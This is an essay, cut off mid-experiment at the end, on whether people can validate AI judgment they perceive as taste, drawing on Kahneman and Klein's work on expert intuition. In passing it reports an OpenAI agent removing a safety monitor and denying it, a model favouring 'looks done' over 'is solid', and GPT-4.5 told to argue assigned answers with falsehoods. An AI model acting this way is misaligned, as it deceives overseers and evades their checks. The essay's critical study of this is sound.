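# Can people validate machine judgment that they experience only as taste?

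## What does it mean to experience a machine's judgment as taste?

Taste is judgment about what is good or worth doing that the judge cannot fully justify with stated reasons. An editor uses taste when cutting a scene that breaks no rule, and an engineer uses it when rejecting a design that meets every requirement. Critics and philosophers have long discussed taste as a human faculty. More recently, some users of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have applied the word to these models too. They report that a model chooses well but that they cannot say how they know. How far to trust that impression depends on what they mean by taste and on what else could have produced it.

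The best-known report of this experience is "Something Big Is Happening", a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. The essay, which reportedly drew more than 80 million views, described his work with GPT-5.3 Codex, then OpenAI's newest model for writing software. *AI and taste*, by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), quotes the key passage, in which Shumer wrote that the model "had something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste." He described taste as an inexplicable sense of what the right call is, and thought the model had this or something so close that the difference was ceasing to matter.

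Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, an abridged version of the essay, described the work he was reacting to. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. In between, the model wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and changed whatever fell short. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect".

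A few days earlier, in *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review*, Shumer (2026) had described the judgment he saw more specifically, writing that when a prompt leaves room for interpretation, the model "tends to choose what I would have chosen". This is a clear standard, but it differs from "the right call", because a model that made all of Shumer's choices would also make his mistakes. Reece also admired the model, but he thought AI could build only "a" version of an app, not the version he wants, because he doesn't know what he wants until he has built, tested and thrown out several attempts over weeks or months. So when he starts, he has no complete preference that a prompt could convey or a model could match.

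### Preference, prediction and conformity

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "taste", which covers at least three things, including personal preference. In *Why We Like Things*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Nguyen traces her habit of ordering cardamom pastries to the years she lived with a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. Nobody can show that she is wrong to like them. If a model ordered for her, she would be the only authority on whether it chose well.

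Taste can also mean skill at predicting what will work. Nguyen retells a journalist's story about Graydon Carter, the longtime editor of *Vanity Fair*, who hired a barback partly because he liked the way the man walked. The barback became a valued editor, and the journalist remembered Carter's instincts as "mostly dead-on". Carter's liking the walk does not settle whether the hire was good. Later events do. (The journalist was also working from memory, which is not the same as a count of Carter's hires.)

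Conformity to a community's standards is another kind of taste. In classical painting, according to Salmagundi's *GOOD TASTE, BAD TASTE, NO TASTE, WHY TASTE?*, the exemplar and the standard were the same thing, and artists and viewers inside the practice could judge with confidence. They lost that confidence in the early nineteenth century, when painters such as Géricault turned from the Bible and ancient myth to contemporary events and their work called for new standards. Scott Alexander's *Contra Everyone On Taste* describes a faster change. Beaux-Arts buildings were the height of American architecture in 1940, but by 1950 no prominent architect was designing them. An architect who kept designing them went from having good taste to having bad taste, even though the designs were the same.

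In his review, Shumer reports a match with his preferences, but in his essay he makes a claim about rightness. The match supports the claim only if his own choices tend to work out, and he offers no record of them. A model could also match his preferences just by making conventional choices. Shumer argues that the internet holds vast amounts of human judgment and that AI companies pay for more data on judgment and taste. *But where does taste come from?* offers a less flattering account, in which anyone who uses a language model as the practitioner gets "the averages". An experienced developer's unstated assumptions are probably close to those of other experienced developers, so a model that filled every gap with the conventional option could seem uncannily personal to many of them.

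### Taste as a social signal

All of this assumes that taste can be right or wrong about something. Nguyen gives reasons to doubt that, at least as the technology industry uses the word. At a startup where she once worked, the chief executive urged staff to watch French New Wave films, and colleagues trusted the senior designers, who dressed in Issey Miyake, for their taste as much as for their work ethic. Lunchtime talk about fashion and the good ceramics in the kitchenette vaguely counted as reasons for the company's success. Nguyen observes that people who invoke taste often fail to explain what it is.

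The word has since spread. Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, describes an industry convinced that personal taste is what will matter once machines do the rest. Nguyen quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling taste "a new core skill". The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that the word is a misnomer. He pointed out that models already absorb human judgments of taste, from literary criticism to numerical ratings of their answers. He thinks industry leaders describe taste as the last human preserve because they are anxious about their own industry losing its skills to automation.

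This scepticism draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued in *Distinction* that social class determines what people like and that cultivating taste is a way to move up in class. In *Taste games*, dynomight summarizes one reading of Bourdieu as the claim that people like things when it benefits them to like them. If that fully explained taste, asking whether a model has good taste would amount to asking whether the right people approve of it.

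Nguyen finds Bourdieu "oppressively jaded" and thinks taste is only partly social. People take many of their likings from others, but those others disagree, so each person still has to choose. She prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Immanuel Kant, in which people cannot prove a judgment of taste and can only "woo the consent of everyone else". On this view, people refine their tastes by explaining them to others who may object. Nguyen's example is the art teacher Josef Albers, whose students criticised one another's work, which he said made them less likely to overrate their own. A user alone with a model does not get this correction from other people.

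Publicly praising a model's taste can also signal the discernment of the person praising it. Shumer tells his readers that he has spent six years building and investing in AI companies, and in both texts he invites them to follow his reviews of new models. He may still be right about GPT-5.3 Codex, but he would probably have sounded much as enthusiastic if he were wrong, so his judgment needs other evidence to support it.

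### Two judges

When a person says a model has taste, both the model and the person are judging. The model chooses one of several options, and the person sees the result and gets the impression that the model chooses well, without independently checking its choices. Either judge can be skilled or unskilled. The person may find a sound choice odd because they cannot see the problem it avoids, or accept a poor one because they would have made the same error. Agreement feels the same to the person whether both judges are skilled or both are unskilled.

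A dispute over a prize-winning story shows how little a reader's impression can settle. The story won a contest sponsored by the magazine *Granta*, but *Taste Is Human*, by biblioracle, calls it almost certainly AI-generated and plainly bad, with a surface lyricism that is "actually nonsense". The contest's judges presumably thought it was good. The critic relies on having read the story, or enough of it, after some 35 years of reading, writing and reviewing fiction. That experience is a serious credential, but the critic is still appealing to taste, and the judges could make a similar appeal.

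*Technologies of Literature* recounts a similar, older dispute. Researchers announced that AI-generated poems had become "more human than human", and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then dismissed ChatGPT's poetry as incompetent and banal. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the researchers claimed that readers could no longer tell the poems from human ones, whereas Davis was asking whether the poems were any good.

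### What a favourable impression could be tracking

A user impressed by a model's judgment would like to believe that the model judges well and is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or something tempts it to do otherwise. When Shumer wrote that GPT-5.3 Codex fills in missing context in a way that "feels aligned" with how he thinks, he meant that it resembles his thinking. A model can closely resemble its user's thinking and still act against the user's intentions when matching that thinking and serving those intentions require different actions.

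The next explanation is that the model judges well but is not aligned. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). An agent that does this could still be good at its assigned work, and a customer who saw only the finished work might well have praised its judgment.

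A model that seems to have taste may only write fluently. Fluent text is easy to read and understand whether or not it is accurate, so readers can mistake polish for good judgment. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes the em dash as an easy way to signal sophistication with one character. Shumer complained of a similar problem in software, where Claude Opus 4.5, a rival model from Anthropic, would sometimes aim for "looks done" over "is solid".

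Fluency explains little of Shumer's own admiration for the model. He found its summaries of its work full of jargon, "a wall of technical mud", and its running commentary sometimes stopped without notice. He also ranked it behind two competitors for visual styling, the one part of the job that most people would call a matter of taste. But the apps worked when he tried them, which suggests real skill, at least in the kind of software he builds. Even there, the model made "poorly thought-out decisions" when he asked it to design other AI agents, and it broke some agents he cared about.

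Shumer's experience is much weaker evidence about whether the model was aligned. He was away for hours at a time and inspected the product afterwards. A capable but unaligned model could have produced the same app as an aligned one.

### Judgment where instructions run out

Developers now rely on models' judgment as a matter of policy. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

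Kant distinguished determining judgment, which applies a general rule to a particular case, from reflective judgment, which starts from the case and works toward something general. He confined reflective judgment largely to natural beauty and art, and *On Evaluation and Its Enemies* extends it to all human evaluation. OpenAI is in effect asking its models for reflective judgment about other people's affairs where it has no rule for the models to apply.

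OpenAI's new Model Spec does not treat a user's approval as proof that the model's judgment was good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases people did not anticipate, where its abilities matter most. The same passage warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should instead consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time for thought. For example, if a user about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, the model may say so but must leave the decision to the user.

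The standard is roughly what a person would endorse after thinking it over, and a user's first impression can be too favorable or too harsh by that standard. For example, a warning about the email may annoy the user at first but seem wise a few days later.

How much the Spec relies on judgment is debatable. Mowshowitz considers it still a document of rules and principles, with its firmest prohibitions unchanged, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. If he is right, the Spec gives the least guidance in the cases that require the most judgment. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

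### What validation would require

Validating a judgment means showing that it tracks a standard other than the impression it makes. Shumer already does some of this by advising users to write clear pass/fail tests before a run begins. He says that with tests the model "becomes a different class of tool". Tests written in advance cannot drift toward whatever the model delivers. But they cover only what the user managed to specify, and the taste, if there is any, lies in the choices the user left open. A model can pass every test and still choose badly among the many designs that would pass.

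To check those open choices, one must first decide which sense of taste is at issue. For preference, users can write down their own choice before they see the model's. Shumer seems to have decided that the model's choice was "what I would have chosen" only after seeing it, and it is easy to mistake an answer already on the screen for one's own. For conformity, other practitioners can rate the choice without knowing whether a person or a model made it. Predictive skill takes longer to check, because someone has to find out whether the design needed rebuilding or whether customers kept using the app. Shumer says of code quality that "you feel it weeks later", but he published his review on 5 February, the day OpenAI announced the model's launch in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), and he does not say how long he had been using the model by then.

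A fair check would also count the misses, including those the user never noticed, and compare the model's picks with a simple alternative. In a field where convention usually works, a model that always chose the conventional option would score well without much judgment.

Even a long record of good outcomes would not settle whether the machine is aligned. Testing that requires a situation in which the action that pleases the evaluator differs from the one the developer or user intended, and people can seldom see such a situation in ordinary work.

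For many choices, the outcome comes too late to help or never comes. If a model advises against a research project and the project is dropped, nobody learns how it would have turned out. The user then has only their impression of the model's judgment to go on, and the reliability of that impression depends on how they formed it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on whether the environment is predictable and the expert gets good feedback. People who judge models have to meet those conditions too.

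## When can expert intuition be trusted?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition worked and wanted executives to rely on theirs more. Both expected to disagree, but after several years they found that they agreed on most points. For instance, they agreed that how sure a person feels about an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

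### Firefighters and nurses

Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work and grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw promising moves that mediocre players often never considered. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment that shows how narrow this skill is. After glancing at a board, masters recalled the position better than novices did if it could have come from a real game, but they had no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly.

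In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list their options. The commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare them. A plausible action came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen or imagined over more than a decade. They then pictured carrying it out to see whether it would work in that building. If they found a flaw they adjusted the plan, and if they couldn't fix it they went on to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. It combines an intuitive step, in which the option comes to mind, with a deliberate one, in which the commander tests it.

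Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used cognitive task analysis, a semi-structured interview method, to ask the nurses about specific incidents and what they had noticed. The interviews revealed a range of cues, some of which were new to the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers.

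Before those interviews, the nurses trusted their judgment but could not justify it, so it looked much like taste. The interviews showed that it rested on signs other people could learn. But Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how often the nurses were right or how often they raised false alarms, so the study is better evidence of where their knowledge came from than of how accurate it was. Much of the research in this tradition has the same weakness, since it usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues.

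### Clinicians and officer candidates

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, study the mental shortcuts behind intuitive errors. Their doubts about experts go back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts included success at school and a patient's propensity for violence. The formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

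Kahneman read Meehl in 1955 while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and how well that candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the training school then showed that the assessments had predicted almost nothing. Kahneman still felt that he understood each new candidate, and he coined the term "illusion of validity" for this kind of confidence.

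The evidence has grown a great deal since Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines the data. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the algorithms did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The paper itself reports that, depending on the analysis, mechanical methods won substantially in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. It puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 percent. More experienced judges did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. An interview had also contributed to Kahneman's confidence in his judgments of officer candidates.

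Kahneman and Klein do not read these results as proof that clinicians are inept. Clinicians and formulas tied in nearly half the comparisons. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. The studies did not show clinicians missing strong, obvious signs that the formulas used. The formulas did well because they could detect weak signs and apply them the same way every time.

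### Intuition as recognition

To explain how both traditions could be right, Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. A nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill does the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to list the differences.

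On this account, a judge's inability to explain a judgment doesn't count for or against it, because good and bad intuitions both come from memory and arrive without reasons. In Shane Frederick's well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, which takes a moment to check, but about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. In other cases people unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they were asked, which psychologists call attribute substitution.

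Asking experts to spell out their cues can even make their judgment worse. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from an accurate written list of its visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list first, presumably because it pointed out features they would have missed. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list. They seem to have had a routine for looking that led them to the relevant features, and the list disrupted it by mixing relevant features with irrelevant ones.

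### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, there has to be something to recognise, and the person must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein's first condition is therefore a high-validity environment, meaning one where observable cues have a stable relationship to later events. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. Stock prices are different, because if public information could predict a rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up.

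That argument shows that the stock market is a low-validity environment without requiring a test of stockbrokers. Low validity is harder to establish for politics. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They may be right, but they partly infer the environment's low validity from the experts' failure, and to that extent it is circular to explain the failure by low validity. They concede that validity is sometimes hard to determine in advance.

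Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others, and a player can learn which.

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which Kahneman and Klein describe as prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed varies with the task. Chess mastery is commonly estimated to take 10,000 hours, though some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000, and a child needs far less practice to recognise a dog. Larrick and Feiler note that researchers got the 10,000-hour figure by finding experts and counting back, so it describes gifted people who were encouraged to continue. They compare the ideal setting for learning to a video game, where the player gets many attempts, sees each result at once and loses little by failing.

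People may not develop skill even when both conditions are met. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but the ones Michael Lewis described in *Moneyball* still paid too much attention to how a player looked.

James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on professions fits the two conditions well. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced people performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Most of the second group forecast or assess human behaviour. Shanteau identified features that separated the two lists, including predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback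 and things that don't change while the expert examines them. Because he drew these features from the lists, the lists illustrate the two conditions but aren't an independent test of them.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Some environments give plenty of feedback and still teach people the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments "wicked". His best example, borrowed from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

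To the doctor, the feedback seemed excellent because it was clear and kept confirming that he was right. He couldn't see that his own examination was producing the result, so more experience could only have made him more confident in his gift.

Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. An emergency-room doctor, for example, sees how a patient responds in the first hours but may never learn what happens in the following months. If the doctor does learn the outcome, later treatment and the patient's own behaviour will have affected it.

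In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer proposed a more general definition of kind and wicked learning environments. Their abstract, quoted in part in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. A learning environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. This definition covers the typhoid doctor, whose experience gave him a false picture of how patients fell ill, but also people who learned nothing false. For example, Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding of the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage. Everything those firefighters know about ordinary fires may be correct and still mislead them about when this building will fall.

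People can learn from others' results as well as their own. Medical students learn the findings of thousands of earlier studies, then practise applying them under supervision. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and it gives someone in a poor learning environment a way to acquire sound judgment. But the group's knowledge also needs testing. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and even a careful student of the best teachers would have learned this harmful treatment.

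### How predictability limits accuracy

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates the judge's contribution from the environment's by treating a judgment and the actual outcome as separate functions of the same cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes an example in which three pathologists rated the severity of patients' Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how many months the patients lived was almost exactly zero.

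Later researchers turned the model into an equation:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Every term is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- R_s is consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgments. It falls when the judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.
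- G is the match between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the judge picks up useful information that the researcher left off the list of cues.

Suppose that the environment's predictability (R_e) is 0.5, that the judge has a consistency of 0.8 and weights the cues perfectly (G = 1), and that C is 0. Accuracy is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Perfect consistency would raise accuracy to 0.50, the maximum with those cues, because practice can't make them more informative. In an environment with a predictability of 0.9, the original judge's accuracy would be 0.72, with no change in skill.

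The cap applies only to the cues on the researcher's list. If C were 0.2 in the first example, the second half of the equation would add about 0.10. The neonatal nurses may have been in that position, since some of the signs they used appeared in no textbook. A researcher who relied on the textbooks would have underestimated how predictable the infections were.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists. Each judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test, and Goldberg compared the judgments with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical clinician had an accuracy of 0.28 and the best one 0.39. Predictability was only 0.46, so even the ideal weighted sum would have been wrong about many patients.

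Goldberg then built a formula for each clinician by finding the weights that best reproduced that person's judgments. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so the formula contained no information that the clinician lacked. Even so, 86 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. When he built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

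Kahneman and Klein say that noise is the only plausible explanation for why the formula beats the clinician it models. The formula applies the clinician's own policy more consistently because it doesn't get tired or distracted. The improvement was small, from 0.28 to 0.31 on average. Based on Goldberg's figures, poor weighting seems to have reduced the clinicians' accuracy more than inconsistency did, because perfect weights would have raised the typical accuracy to about 0.40 even with the same inconsistency. Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35, which was better than the typical formula.

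Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights also beat real judges, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. If random weights are good enough, then a formula that outdoes the clinician it copies is weak evidence that the clinician had a sound policy but applied it inconsistently. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, still found that models of judges did better than the judges, especially when the researchers scored both against an objective outcome.

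*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 task environments from 78 papers. Kaufmann and colleagues used 49 tasks. They excluded tasks in which judges received feedback along the way because they wanted conditions closer to ordinary working life.

| | Predictability (R_e) | Match of weights (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
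| Worked example | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Goldberg, typical clinician | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, average | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, average | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

(The last row corrects only for differences in sample size. When Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for measurement error and similar problems, average accuracy came to 0.45.)

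Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between how predictable a task was and how accurately people weighted its cues or how consistently they judged. This suggests that much of the poor accuracy in noisy tasks comes from the task rather than the person. They also found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue relates to the outcome. This qualifies the second condition, because someone who learns only whether each judgment was right still has to work out why.

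Kaufmann and colleagues expected experts to beat students, but the students scored slightly higher, at 0.40 against 0.37. This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because the two groups mostly did different tasks and only one study compared them directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) criticises the method as a whole, the regression version of the lens model, for concentrating on how accurate people's judgments are and neglecting how they reach them.

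### Skill in part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor who is good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Expert accuracy can vary widely even within one field, such as weather forecasting. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, temperature forecasts correlated 0.96 with what happened, and precipitation forecasts correlated between 0.71 and 0.74. In a separate study, seven meteorologists judged the chance of hail from radar scans, and the correlation was only 0.43.

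Expert intuition can be trustworthy on one question but not on another that sounds almost the same. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock is worth, largely by comparing its earnings with what the market currently pays for earnings, but has almost no chance of reliably predicting how the price will change. Similarly, sports experts set point spreads that correspond well to the actual margins of victory, but they can't predict which teams will beat the spread.

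Kahneman and Klein had different dangers in mind. Klein thought of experts who do one job and occasionally meet a strange case. He thought good experts often notice when this happens, as some physicians do when a patient fits no familiar category. Kahneman worried more about professionals who apply knowledge that works well for one purpose to another. A psychotherapist may get plenty of feedback about how a patient reacts this week but very little about how the patient is doing five years later. Real success with short-term predictions makes the long-term ones feel more reliable than they are. Both the professional and observers have trouble telling where the skill ends.

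### Why confidence doesn't settle it

Kahneman and Klein say there is "no subjective marker" that separates skilled intuitions from lucky guesses or errors, so people can't tell them apart by how they feel. People also can't observe where a thought came from. Their confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality, so weak evidence that repeats the same point can make them very confident. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people who can build a simple, coherent story will feel confident whether or not it is well grounded.

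People also state such judgments too assertively, and others believe them more than they should. Klein agreed in the same interview that by the time executives reach high positions, they are good at making others trust their judgment, even when that judgment has no strong basis.

Some experts' confidence does match their accuracy. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time, but when meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. Experienced bridge players are nearly as well calibrated. These people make many predictions and soon find out how each one turned out, which trains both their judgment and their sense of how far to trust it. Professionals in such fields also tend to refuse questions outside their competence. An outsider can put some weight on an expert's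 confidence, but only after finding out that the expert gets frequent, prompt feedback.

Kahneman and Klein accept the saying that true experts know when they don't know. But they add that non-experts lack this awareness, so experts and non-experts can sound equally sure.

### What the two still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein enjoyed stories about bureaucratic procedures failing. They also had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong.

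Kahneman and Klein agreed that algorithms outperform people in two situations. When validity is very low, a formula can find and consistently use signs too weak for people to handle. When validity is very high, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. But Klein's side stresses how much a good algorithm needs, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. Kahneman usually saw organisations' resistance to formal methods as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the methods.

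In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman and Klein also disagree about checklists. Klein wants pilots to use them but thinks that ambiguous situations call for expertise, because somebody has to judge whether the condition for each step holds. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in uncertain situations, to guard against overconfidence. He would also delay intuition until all the information is in, so that an early impression does not distort what follows. Klein fears that techniques for avoiding error can also hinder insight. Both recommend Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why.

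Klein and Kahneman's most far-reaching disagreement was about the many decisions made in conditions less predictable than firefighting but more predictable than picking stocks. Klein said that most corporate decisions don't meet the test of high validity but are far above the situations that worried him, so executives should listen to their intuitions and then deliberately test them. Kahneman was warier of intuition, particularly about problems that are unique or nearly so. Their paper doesn't settle the disagreement, because it gives no threshold for how predictable an environment must be before an intuition about it is worth having.

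## Do users of AI get the feedback that would make their impressions reliable?

Someone who thinks a model has good judgment is also making an intuitive judgment, so the two conditions for trusting intuition, valid cues and enough feedback to learn them, apply to that person too. Tasks differ greatly in how valid their cues are and how much feedback they provide.

| Task | Validity of the cues the user can see | Speed of feedback | Does the user learn how the rejected option would have turned out? |
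|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | High for whatever the tests cover, lower for design | Minutes for the tests, weeks or longer for design flaws | Often, because running a second version is cheap |
| Medical advice | Mixed, because many signs mean little to a patient | Days to years | Rarely |
| Career advice | Low to moderate | Months to years | Almost never |
| Choice of research direction | Low | Months to years | Only if someone else pursues it |
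| Moral advice | Disputed, because people disagree about what makes the advice right | Approval or regret may come quickly, but neither settles the question | No |

(The entries are rough estimates, not measurements.)

A user's cues can be much worse than an expert's. A physician may recognise a disease from signs that mean nothing to the patient. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) note that patients often depend on expertise they cannot check for themselves. In simulated medical and academic-advising sessions, people lowered their ratings of a human expert who visibly made a mistake. But a patient who asks a model about a rash may never notice that it made one.

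*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons users get poor feedback on AI advice. The results of financial, dietary and career advice arrive late. A job application or business decision can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to consult models about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors.

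Of the cases in the table, code with tests gives users the best feedback, but only on part of the job. A developer who sees a hundred tests pass has good evidence that the model writes working code, but hardly any about whether its design will suit next year's requirements. Success on the part with quick feedback can make the rest feel reliable too, as it can for professionals with fractionated expertise.

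### The option nobody tried

People see what follows from the option they choose, but seldom what would have followed from the one they reject. Even prompt and clear outcomes can therefore leave out half of what the user needs to know. In a 1978 paper, Hogarth and the decision researcher Hillel Einhorn used this problem to help explain why people stay confident in poor judgment.

Suppose a manager asks a model which of two applicants to hire, follows its advice 50 times and is happy with 40 of the hires. Whether the model showed good judgment depends on how the 50 rejected applicants would have done. If the applicants were generally strong, 40 of the rejected ones might have done well too, and tossing a coin would have worked as well. If 45 would have done well, following the model led to five fewer good hires than picking the other applicant each time. If only 25 would have, it led to 15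 more. The manager can't tell these cases apart without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

The manager also affects the results. Someone who trusts the model's choice may give the new employee more help and better assignments, and some of the 40 may have succeeded for that reason. The typhoid doctor also caused the results that seemed to prove him right, though with far worse consequences.

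Knowing how often a randomly chosen applicant succeeds would help the manager judge the model, but 50 hires would still be a small sample. If that rate were 70 percent, 40 successes in 50 hires would be weak evidence that the model does better, because the record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. If the model's true rate were 80 percent, the manager would need about 150 hires to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level.

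Decision theorists recommend judging a decision by how the person made it, since the outcome also depends on things nobody controls. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, say that people find this strongly counterintuitive. They suggest that people have spent their lives learning from outcomes, which are visible and often clear, while the quality of a decision process is hard to assess. They also cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's observation that experiments are among the most powerful ways to learn from experience but the least feasible. A manager could let chance decide some hires and compare the results, but few would agree to that.

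Users of AI may not notice that anything is missing. *What you see* considers the possibility that people who receive selected information never ask what they are not seeing.

### A model that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that directly tested how much people learn about a model from its record. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got only 49 percent right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false statements.

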